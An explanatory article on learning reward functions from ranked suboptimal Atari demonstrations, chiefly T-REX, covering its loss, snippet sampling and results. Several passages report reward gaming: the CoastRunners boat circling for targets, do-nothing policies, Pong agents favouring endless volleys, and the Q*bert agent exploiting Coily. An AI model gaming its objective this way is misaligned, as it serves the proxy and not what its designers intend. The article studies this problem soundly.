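# Learning reward functions from ranked suboptimal demonstrations in video games

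## What is a reward learned from ranked play?

A reward learned from ranked play is a goal for a game-playing program that a neural network learns from recordings ranked from worst to best, so nobody has to write the goal down. The network learns to give each moment of play a number, so that the numbers in a better recording add up to more than those in a worse one. A new program then trains to maximize the total of these numbers instead of the game's own score. The recordings can all be poor, as long as some are better than others. The hope is that the difference between terrible and mediocre play indicates what good play looks like.

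The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. In the Atari racing game Enduro, for example, the player earns points by passing other cars. Many times a second, the agent receives an observation, here the picture on the screen, and responds with an action, here a joystick movement. At each step it also receives a reward, a number that usually equals the change in the score since the last step. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard software for experiments with such agents, which lets a program play hundreds of games for the Atari 2600 console. Its pictures are 160 by 210 pixels, and its joystick has 18 possible actions.

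The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, nowadays a neural network. A recording of one stretch of play is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is its return:

return = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Many systems discount later rewards by multiplying each by a higher power of a number just below 1, so that points earned sooner count for more. During training, the agent plays, observes the rewards that follow, and adjusts its policy to increase its expected return, without being told which actions to take.

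### Goals that are hard to write down

All this assumes that the reward expresses what the designer wants. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case where it did not. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Similarly, in the Atari games Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, Bellemare and colleagues got their best scores from a policy that did nothing, because an agent that does nothing loses no points.

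Other goals have no score to begin with. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is unclear what formula would reward a backflip, but a person can watch two short clips and say which looks more like one. About 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour, were enough. With roughly 1,300 more, they taught an Enduro agent to drive level with the other cars, which the game's own score does not reward.

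Sometimes a person cannot demonstrate a behaviour but can still judge it. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, considered swarms of small robots, where an expert can hardly design a reward or act out the part of one robot, but can often still rank the robots' attempts. Judging is easier even in an ordinary video game, because a judge only has to recognise a good outcome. A demonstrator has to know how to play, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) observed in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

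### Copying the player, or inferring the goal

If someone can play the game, the simplest approach is to record them and copy what they do. Behavioural cloning does this by training a network, with supervised learning, to predict the demonstrator's action from the screen image, without using a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the reward the demonstrator was pursuing, then trains an agent on it.

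Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) write in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that a cloned policy remains useful as long as the learned link between situations and actions holds, while an inferred reward remains useful as long as it describes the desired behaviour. If the demonstrator in Enduro never left the road, for example, a cloned driver that drifts onto the verge has no example to follow, but an agent with a reward for passing cars can find its way back by trial and error.

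Neither approach copes well with a bad demonstrator. The clone reproduces the driver's crashes. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the driver's goal instead of copying the moves, but it usually assumes that the demonstrations are close to optimal. If the driver hits every third car, the algorithm looks for a reward under which hitting every third car is nearly optimal. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) called this a critical flaw. They argued that such methods seek a reward that justifies the demonstrations, when they should seek one that explains why some are better than others. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) still describes suboptimal experts as a central concern of the field.

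The tie to the demonstrator's level is looser than this makes it sound, though. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, pointed out that several later versions treat the demonstrator as noisy. They assume that the probability of an action grows exponentially with the return the demonstrator could expect after it:

P(action | situation) ∝ exp(expected return after that action)

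Under this assumption, small mistakes are common and serious ones are rare. An agent that optimises the inferred reward can avoid these mistakes and so outperform the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues accept that this works when errors are limited and occasional. It helps much less when a driver is always bad, because consistent errors look like a different goal rather than noise.

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) is a newer exception. It added exploration incentives to imitation learning and averaged 5.33 times the expert's score over six Atari games. The method still averaged 4.71 times the expert's score without its adversarial imitation reward, which scores the agent's play by how closely it resembles the expert's. With that reward alone, the average was 0.37 times, so most of the gain seems to have come from something other than closer imitation. One plausible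 reason is that in many Atari games a player must stay alive to see anything new, so exploring also tends to raise the score. That would not help with a goal like driving level with the other cars.

### The reward that is zero everywhere

Inverse reinforcement learning has a second problem, which would remain even if every demonstrator were perfect. A reward of zero in every situation fits any set of demonstrations, because every trajectory then has a return of zero and every policy is optimal. In a driving game, for example, steering into the nearest car would be as good as the expert's driving.

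The general problem is that a large set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). More data of the same kind does not solve it, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch noted in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. This is sensible if the demonstrator is good, but with a bad demonstrator it makes the first problem worse, since it favours whichever reward most clearly ranks the bad driving above other policies.

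A single strict ranking gets rid of the all-zero reward. If recording B is better than recording A, the learned reward has to satisfy

return(A) < return(B)

and zero is not less than zero. Any other constant reward fails the same test when the two recordings are equally long. When B is longer, a constant positive reward passes, because every extra frame adds to the total. That loophole matters in games where better players survive longer.

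A single comparison cannot identify the right reward. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the better of two Enduro drivers both stays on the road and passes more cars, a reward for either habit fits the ranking equally well. Another recording can separate the two habits if its driver stays on the road, passes nobody and ranks near the bottom. A ranking of many recordings is therefore much more informative than a ranking of two. A full ranking of n trajectories contains n(n−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a dozen recordings supply 66.

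### From ranked robots to T-REX

Learning from rankings predates its use in video games. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot tried out a policy and an expert ranked the attempt against earlier ones. A program then fitted a scoring rule to the rankings and used it to search for a promising new policy, which the robot tried next. The program grouped the readings from the robot's sensors and motors into typical states and gave each state a weight. An attempt's score was the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the share of time the robot spent in that state. The researchers aimed to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings.

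Brown and colleagues later described the existing work of this kind as limited to rewards that are linear in hand-crafted features. The description doesn't quite fit Akrour and colleagues, whose features came from automatic clustering, but their reward was still a weighted sum over a short list of states, which is much simpler than a reward computed from screen images. After the usual shrinking and stacking of frames, an Atari observation consists of 28,224 numbers. Tucker and colleagues compared this with 376 for Humanoid, one of the harder simulated robots.

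Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network. Their agent played, a person compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, the network's rewards were adjusted to match the person's choices, and the agent continued training with the adjusted rewards. The human-trained runs used 5,500 comparisons per Atari game, and no task took more than about five hours of human time. In Enduro, the agent did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score. A beginner rarely passes a car by luck, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas the human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing one.

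In this scheme, people kept supplying comparisons as the agent improved. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley over and over. They concluded that human feedback has to be collected throughout training.

Tucker and colleagues tried to learn the reward from expert play alone. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which two networks train against each other. One plays the game, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell that play from the expert's. The discriminator's output serves as the reward. This had worked on simulated robots, but on Atari the plain version never beat random play. Part of the difficulty is that game rewards are abrupt, so moving a shot by one pixel can decide whether it earns points.

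The method did better when the discriminator had a larger pool of examples. It came close to the expert in Catcher, a very simple game of falling blocks, and scored some points in Enduro. The Enduro agents learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but they still ran into other cars and scored far below the expert's 400-odd points. Brown and colleagues called these results "unsuccessful", which is about right for the original method but slightly too strong for the improved version. Tucker and colleagues hoped that a newly published way of restraining the discriminator would help. The imitation method that averaged 0.37 of the expert's score in the 2025 experiments on six Atari games was built on that idea, and it came out ahead only in Krull.

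In 2019, Brown and colleagues combined these ideas in Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX. They kept the neural network and the pairwise comparisons, but took the comparisons from a set of recordings ranked before training began, so nobody has to answer questions while the agent learns. Video of the screen is enough, because the method does not need the demonstrator's actions. In seven of eight Atari games, the agent outscored the best recording it had learned from.

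This is hard to reconcile with the warning about comparisons gathered in advance. The most likely explanation is that the T-REX recordings varied considerably in quality, because they came from several stages of another agent's progress, while Christiano and colleagues had only an untrained agent's play to compare at the start of training. That can't fully explain the difference, however, since in Pong the T-REX reward also ended up favouring long games that nobody clearly wins.

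### Why the tests take place in games

A learned reward is easier to check in a game, which has a score, than in a task like tidying a kitchen, where nobody has the correct reward to compare it with. Researchers can hide the score from the learner, train an agent on the learned reward, and then see how many points the agent earns. Ibarz and colleagues explained that the score can also replace the human judge. A few lines of code can pick whichever clip earned more points, which makes it practical to run hundreds of experiments. These experiments also run quickly because the Atari software can reach 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times faster than the console.

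To hide the score, Brown and colleagues blanked out the parts of the screen that show points and remaining lives. Christiano and colleagues also withheld the signal that a life or game had ended, because an agent can learn from that signal alone that dying is bad.

One weakness of Atari as a test bed is that its games present the agent with nearly the same situations every time. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) asked whether agents there learn a skill or roughly memorise a route, and built Procgen, a set of 16 simple games with randomly generated levels. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels seemed to make good progress, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. Closing the gap between familiar and new levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. A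 network that learns a reward from a dozen Atari recordings could likewise give high rewards to particular screens instead of to good play.

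## How does a ranking become a reward function?

T-REX trains the reward network to predict which of two recordings ranks higher, using the ranking to supply the correct answers. This training needs no access to the game. DI-engine's *TREX*, the documentation for an open-source version, describes it as a simple binary classification problem, like sorting photographs into cats and dogs.

### From twelve recordings to two snippets

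To make the Atari recordings, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the real score with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They saved copies of the policy, usually every 50 updates, and used the copies to record twelve full games. In Enduro they began saving only at update 3,100, because the agent scored nothing in the first 3,000.

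The researchers sorted the recordings by score and gave the network only their order. If one Enduro recording scored 84 points and another 40, the network learns that the first is better, but not by how much. A person could supply the same order by comparing recordings in pairs or rating each one on a scale.

At each training step, the program draws two recordings, cuts a snippet of the same length from each, and passes every observation in both snippets through the reward network. Each observation, or frame, is a stack of four consecutive screen images, so that movement is visible. The network outputs one number per frame, the predicted reward, and the sum of these numbers is the snippet's return. Because the snippets are equally long, a constant positive reward can no longer match the ranking by favouring the longer recording.

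### The probability and the loss

The program next converts the two returns into a probability. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If A is the snippet from the worse recording, B the snippet from the better one, and R the predicted return, then

P(B ranks above A) = exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(B)) gives a more convenient form:

P(B ranks above A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A)))]

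The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that only the difference between the returns matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compared the formula to the Elo rating system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. On that scale, a difference of 1 in return corresponds to about 174 rating points.

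The loss measures how little probability the network gave to the correct order:

L(θ) = − Σ ln { exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] }

where R(A) = Σ r̂(s) over the frames s in A, and R(B) = Σ r̂(s) over the frames s in B

Here θ is the set of all adjustable weights in the network, s is one frame, and r̂(s) is the reward the network predicts for that frame with its current weights. The outer sum runs over the pairs of snippets, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss for a pair would be 0 if the network gave the correct order a probability of 1, and it rises without limit as that probability approaches 0.

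This is the two-class version of the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers. The blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* (2021) explains that it can also handle ties. For a tie, the program gives each order a target probability of one half, so the loss is lowest when the two returns are equal.

Suppose each snippet has only three frames. The network predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 for the worse snippet and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 for the better one. The returns are 0.6 and 1.6, so the difference is 1. The probability of the correct order is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. The predicted returns put the snippets in the correct order, but the probability is still well below 1.

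### How each frame's reward changes

To reduce the loss, the program needs to know how the loss responds to each predicted reward. Call the difference between the returns D = R(B) − R(A). Differentiating −ln P gives

∂L/∂D = −(1 − P)

Every reward in B enters D once with a plus sign, and every reward in A enters it once with a minus sign. So

∂L/∂r̂(s) = −(1 − P) for each frame in B

∂L/∂r̂(s) = +(1 − P) for each frame in A

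Training moves the rewards in the direction that lowers the loss. In the example, 1 − P is 0.27, so each frame of the better snippet gets an upward push of 0.27 and each frame of the worse one gets a downward push of 0.27, whatever its current reward. If the program could change the rewards directly and moved each one by a tenth of its push, the better snippet's rewards would become about 0.53, 0.43 and 0.73, and the worse snippet's about 0.17, 0.07 and 0.27. The probability of the correct order would rise to 0.76 and the loss would fall to 0.27.

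The size of the push depends on how wrong the prediction was:

| Better return minus worse return | Probability of the correct order | Loss | Push on each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If an untrained network gives every snippet about the same return, it starts near the second row. Pairs it has learned to order confidently soon have little effect on training, and most of the later training comes from pairs it still gets wrong.

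In practice the program can't change the rewards one by one. It changes the weights, which all frames share:

change in θ ∝ (1 − P) × [Σ ∂r̂(s)/∂θ over B − Σ ∂r̂(s)/∂θ over A]

Raising the reward for one frame of a car being overtaken also raises it for similar frames in other recordings. If the same frame appears in both snippets, its two contributions cancel.

### Finding the frames that matter

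The loss doesn't identify which moment made the better recording better. If an Enduro driver overtakes a car in one frame of a snippet and follows an empty road in the other 49, the predicted rewards for all 50 frames get the same gradient. The network can learn to separate overtaking from empty road only because, over many pairs, overtaking is more common in the better snippets and empty road is not.

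Suppose the better snippets in a batch contain 30 frames of overtaking and the worse ones 10, while both contain 200 frames of empty road. At the start of training, when each push is 0.5, overtaking receives a net push of 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10, and empty road receives none. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) likewise argued that features that become rarer as play gets worse probably deserve a positive reward, and that features equally common at every level can be ignored. Their method, D-REX, generates ranked recordings by adding more and more random actions to a cloned policy, then fits the reward as T-REX does.

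This kind of counting can go wrong even when every comparison is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single choice between three actions, where the first is worth 1 and the others nothing. One player always picks the first action. Two others pick the second action except on rare occasions, say once in a hundred, when they pick the first. A fourth always picks the third. The ranker correctly places each of the first three players above the fourth and makes no other comparison.

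Among rewards that are never negative and add up to 1, the one that minimises the T-REX loss assigns everything to the second action and nothing to the first, because two of the three comparisons favour players who mostly chose the second. An agent trained on this reward would always choose the second action, which is worthless.

The example is less damaging to T-REX than it looks because it omits the comparisons between the perfect player and the two mediocre ones. A full ranking includes both comparisons, and adding them to the calculation moves the whole reward to the first action. The example also fixes the total reward, so one action can gain reward only if another loses it, a constraint that a neural network doesn't have. Still, the example shows that the mix of pairs affects the learned reward. If most of the training pairs compare mediocre play with terrible play, the reward will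 mostly reflect the differences between the two.

Other methods try to assign credit to individual steps more directly. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) adds a second loss that shifts a snippet's predicted return towards the steps that matter most for predicting what happens next. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights the steps by comparing them with expert recordings. In three tasks with a simulated robot arm, this worked better than adding the second loss, apparently because that loss can conflict with the first. But the search-based method needs expert recordings, which T-REX was designed to do without.

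### Why T-REX cuts the recordings up

Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, and the Atari reward network has roughly 65,000 adjustable weights, so it could easily fit the rankings of those pairs by memorising a few distinctive screens. Comparing short snippets of the recordings provides far more examples. A 1,000-frame recording contains 951 different 50-frame snippets, so two such recordings can provide about 900,000 pairs of snippets. Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs for most games, using snippets of 50 to 100 frames.

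*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) states the rule for labelling the pairs. If one recording ranks above another, every snippet from the first ranks above every snippet of the same length from the second. The 6,000 pairs therefore contain no more human judgement than the original 66, but they vary which frames appear together, which makes it harder to fit the labels by memorising a screen.

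Some labels are wrong because each snippet is labelled by the rank of its whole recording. A driver who finishes with a high score may spend several seconds stuck behind a lorry, and a poor driver may have a lucky spell. Suppose that 30 percent of the snippets from the better recording contain an overtaking move, against 10 percent from the worse one. If the program draws one of each at random, then in 27 percent of pairs only the snippet labelled better contains overtaking. In 7 percent only the snippet labelled worse does, so the label is wrong in this respect. In the remaining 66 percent, either both snippets contain overtaking or neither does.

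The correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones by almost four to one, so overtaking gets a positive reward, but the wrong labels limit how large that reward becomes. When exactly one snippet contains overtaking, it has the better label 27 times out of 34, or 79 percent of the time. A network that bases reward only on overtaking minimizes the loss by predicting that probability, which requires a difference in return of ln(27/7), or about 1.35. Without wrong labels, a larger difference would always lower the loss.

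To reduce the number of bad pairs, Brown and colleagues required the snippet from the worse recording to start no later than the snippet from the better one. This rules out comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one, since by the end of a bad game the player may well have got further than a good player has at the start. They found that this rule worked better than cutting snippets at random, and suggested that it also encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

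That second effect also has a drawback. Suppose two recordings are equally long, and the program picks the worse snippet's start at random, then picks the better snippet's start at random from later than that point. The worse snippet starts halfway through on average, and the better one three-quarters of the way through. A network can therefore get many pairs right by recognising late stages of the game. This is harmless in Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball. The highest-reward screen that Brown and colleagues found had many bricks missing, and the lowest-reward screen had the wall intact. The effect could be misleading in a game where the scenery changes whether or not the player does anything useful.

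Another way to avoid wrong labels is to skip pairs that are too close in rank. In the simulated-robot experiments with D-REX, Brown and colleagues discarded a pair if the shares of random actions in the two recordings differed by less than 0.3, which made training more stable. But the discarded pairs are the ones from which the reward function could learn finer distinctions.

In Enduro, the first T-REX agents scored no points when their reward was learned from short snippets. One likely reason is that a few seconds of mediocre driving look much like a few seconds of bad driving. Brown and colleagues switched to 2,000 pairs of whole games, which they shortened by keeping only every third to sixth frame. The problem does not seem inherent to the game, since D-REX later learned a useful Enduro reward from snippets of 50 to 200 frames, using 40,000 pairs and recordings that varied widely in how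 many random actions they contained.

### What the formula assumes

The loss assumes that each frame has its own value and that one recording is better than another because its frame values have a higher total. Under this assumption, the order of events doesn't matter, and neither does anything that happens after the last frame.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people don't judge short clips by adding up the rewards in them. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In another clip, a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. Only the second car has been penalised, so the first clip has the higher total reward even though its car is about to crash.

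They proposed that people compare regret instead, meaning how much worse the player did than the best that was possible. In a game without chance,

regret = V(start) − [R(clip) + V(end)]

where R(clip) is the sum of the true rewards in the clip, and V is the best return still available from a given situation. Suppose that a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 1. The first car starts safe, with V = 0, and ends with V = −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second starts in a position where a scrape is the best possible outcome, with V = −1, and then ends safe, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. When Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a simple grid world, regret predicted them better than summed reward did.

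This objection is weaker against T-REX than against methods that ask people about short clips. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two theories agree when both recordings start in the same situation, run to the end of the game and involve no chance. T-REX ranks whole games, which roughly meet these conditions. Each snippet takes its ranking from the whole game, so that ranking already reflects what happened after the snippet ended. A car heading for a wall will appear more often in low-ranked games, so the network can learn to give it a low reward before the crash.

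There is some evidence that this happens. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward that Brown and colleagues learned with D-REX gave a large penalty when an enemy was about to hit the player. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar on simulated robots, where the learned reward was positive for behaviour that usually led to high reward later. They suggested that this was why their agents did slightly better with 1,400 comparisons than agents trained on the true reward.

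Early signals like these make a game easier to learn, but they also make the learned reward partly a measure of how promising a position is rather than what the player has achieved. An agent that maximises total reward collects that reward again for every frame it spends in a promising position, even if it never goes on to score.

The formula also assumes that a frame contains everything relevant to its value. T-REX's network receives only four screen images, not the player's actions or any memory of earlier events. It could learn to reward being ahead of another car, but not to penalise driving the same stretch of road twice, unless something on the screen revealed the repetition. Christiano and colleagues noted that a network with a memory could in principle score whole sequences.

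The third assumption concerns mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a ranker often confuses recordings of similar quality and almost never confuses very different ones. Real people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, which changes the probability to

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

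Allowing for random answers can greatly reduce the effect of a mistaken label. Suppose the network correctly predicts a higher return for the snippet labelled worse, by a margin of 5. The ordinary loss pushes each frame's reward by 0.99 towards the mistake, while the loss that allows for random answers pushes it by only 0.11. T-REX doesn't include this correction, although its snippets arguably need it more, because a brilliant few seconds from a bad game is labelled worse than a dull few seconds from a good one, however obvious the difference.

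Rankings without any mistakes also cause trouble. Knox and colleagues proved that if people choose by summed reward and never err, even unlimited comparisons may fail to identify a suitable reward function. Occasional errors help because people make more of them when two options are close in reward, so the error rate indicates how large the difference is. Without errors, demonstrations with ten, one and no overtakings are ranked in the same order as demonstrations with two, one and none, so the ranking doesn't show how much better the best one is.

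Despite these problems, summed rewards with a cross-entropy loss remain the standard approach, according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). The paper also tested a different loss in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, and the resulting rewards produced more distinct driving styles than those learned with cross-entropy.

### Training an agent on the finished reward

After training, the reward network's weights stay fixed. A new agent then plays the game, and its reinforcement learning algorithm uses the network's output for the current frame in place of the change in score. Brown and colleagues trained their Atari agents this way for 50 million frames with PPO, but any other reinforcement learning algorithm could replace PPO. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025), developed at the games company Electronic Arts, uses offline reinforcement learning, in which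 the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without playing during training. It trains the reward network with the same loss and randomly cut snippets, then uses the network to label every step in the recordings with a reward.

Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. Their program trained several reward networks and chose the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. It requested comparisons less often as training went on.

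Comparing clips directly takes many more judgements than ranking whole games. Brown and colleagues contrasted their 66 comparisons with the 3,400 labels that Ibarz and colleagues had used in a similar scheme. The difference in effort is smaller than the difference in counts, because a judge has to watch twelve whole games to rank them, while Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only three to five seconds for each pair of clips. The contractors also judged the clips themselves, so their labels avoided the errors that T-REX introduces when it labels snippets by the ranking of the games they come from.

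The more important difference is which situations the judgements cover. As an agent improves, it reaches parts of the game that its early play never showed. Christiano and colleagues blamed this shift for the failures they saw when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. T-REX has the same weakness, since an agent that outplays all twelve recordings will reach screens that none of them contains, and T-REX depends on its fixed scoring network to give sensible rewards there. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises both T-REX and D-REX for this, and its own method keeps updating the scoring network with new play during training.

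## How well do agents trained on these rewards play?

Agents trained with T-REX usually outscore the recordings they learned from, sometimes by a wide margin, but in some games they score zero. Most of the evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Brown and colleagues on eight Atari games, with twelve ranked recordings per game.

### The 2019 Atari scores

The researchers compared T-REX with two imitation methods. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) uses random play to learn which action causes which change, then infers the demonstrator's actions from video and copies them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) rewards the agent for play that a discriminator can't distinguish from the demonstrator's.

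| Game | Best recording | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX scored higher than the best recording in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that recording's score in four. BCO never reached the average score of the recordings. GAIL reached it only in Space Invaders, although it was given the demonstrator's actions and ten recordings from the stage of training that produced the best one.

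In some games even the best recording has a low score, so beating it doesn't mean an agent plays well. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) lists scores of 729 in Enduro, 386 in Breakout and 5,861 in Seaquest for DQN, a well-known algorithm that trains on the real score. T-REX scored about 80 percent as much as DQN in Enduro and more than half as much in Breakout, but only an eighth as much in Seaquest. In Pong, T-REX lost on average.

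The T-REX figures are also the best of three training runs, each averaged over 30 games. Picking the best run requires the true score, so someone who uses T-REX because no score exists can't pick it and should expect results closer to those of a typical run. The published table doesn't include results for the other two runs.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) reused the same twelve recordings in five of the games. Instead of fitting one reward function, its method draws 200,000, with those that fit the ranking better appearing more often. Agents trained on the average of these functions beat the best recording in all five games. But scores can vary widely between reward functions learned from the same ranking. In Enduro, the agent trained on the average scored 488, while one trained on the single most probable function scored only 135.

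### Human players, mazes and long games

Brown and colleagues also tried recordings of novice human players in five games, again using twelve per game, ranked by true score. These results are also the best of three runs.

| Game | Best novice game | Average novice game | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818 | 551 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 440 | 6,869 |
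| Space Invaders | 470 | 290 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864 | 20,000 |

The researchers noted that Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman both require the player to navigate a maze while balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. Hero, where T-REX also failed, similarly requires the player to blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies.

*SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (2025) suggests another reason, which is that different sections of a long game are hard to compare. This matters because T-REX learns by comparing snippets. In Breakout, every snippet shows the same wall with more or fewer bricks missing. In Hero, a snippet from a good game might show the player walking down an empty corridor, while one from a bad game shows the player destroying an enemy in a different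 part of the mine. The corridor snippet would still be labelled as better because it came from the better game.

An agent can score zero because its learned reward is bad or because it failed to find any rewarding behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues separated these two causes in their own experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, failure to find rewarding behaviour could explain the zero by itself, because DQN scores zero there even when trained on the real score. In Hero, the learned reward is the more likely cause, because the agent that made the recordings used the same learning algorithm as the T-REX agent and reached 13,235 points with the true reward.

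The maze explanation doesn't cover every failure. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* ran the published T-REX code on human play in 20 Atari games. The agents scored zero in eight games with 30 minutes of play per game, and still scored zero in six with 300 minutes. Those six include Seaquest, Road Runner and Freeway, none of which is a maze game. In Enduro, the average score was 0.9, compared with 587 in the original experiment.

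Behavioural cloning, which simply copies the player, outscored T-REX in 12 of the 20 games when given the same 300 minutes of play. It scored 386 in Enduro and 28 in Freeway. T-REX won mostly in shooting games and in Breakout, where it scored 53 against cloning's 1.7. The comparison is slightly unfair to T-REX because only cloning uses the player's actions, but the result still matters to anyone choosing between the methods.

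Lack of data can explain only some of this. Thirty minutes of data gave only two recordings, and so one comparison, but 300 minutes at about 15 minutes per recording gives roughly 20 recordings and 190 comparisons. A more likely problem is that the recordings differed too little in quality. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so even the worse recordings may have been fairly competent. The original recordings varied more in quality because they came from an agent that was still learning the game.

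The reward network may also have responded to the wrong parts of the screen. In the same experiments, a second loss was added to encourage the network to respond to where the human player had looked. With 300 minutes of play, this raised the score from 53 to 438 in Breakout and from 0 to 729 in Seaquest. In Breakout, the improved network responded to the ball, while the original one didn't. The rankings hadn't changed, so the original network had missed something it could have learned from the same recordings. But the extra loss made almost no difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge or Enduro.

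### Robots and a lunar lander

T-REX also worked on two of the three simulated robots that Brown and colleagues tried. The two-legged HalfCheetah travelled at most 12.5 units in its worst set of recordings, but the agent T-REX trained from them travelled 46.9. T-REX did worse with the four-legged Ant, which travelled only 7.3 units after training on a set of recordings that reached 54.6.

DI-engine's open-source version of T-REX provides a small independent check. In Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, the best demonstration scored about −50 and the T-REX agent reached 200.

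### Can the reward recognise better play?

An agent can reliably beat its training recordings only if the learned reward function gives higher scores to play that is better than any of them. Brown and colleagues tested this extrapolation by plotting true return against the reward network's predicted return for recordings of widely varying quality, including some much better than the twelve used for training. If the network extrapolates well, its predictions keep rising with true return beyond the best training recording.

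This happened in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left and all the protective barriers intact. None of the training recordings showed a cleared screen, so the network must have extrapolated from a trend in them, presumably that fewer aliens are better.

The predictions were less accurate in Hero, Pong and Q\*bert. The Hero network had learned something sensible, since it gave its lowest reward to a screen where the player's own bomb kills the player instead of destroying the wall, but its highest-reward screen was hard to interpret. On the robots, the correlation was weakest for Ant.

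The plots are consistent with the failures on Hero and Ant, but not with two of the successes, Q\*bert and Pong, where the agent beat the best demonstration it learned from even though its reward tracked the score poorly.

### Q\*bert: a high score from a poor reward

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while a snake called Coily gives chase. The T-REX agent scored 32,346 points, about 40 times as many as the best recording. Brown and colleagues found that it had learned to earn points by repeatedly making Coily jump off the edge, a trick that none of the recordings contained.

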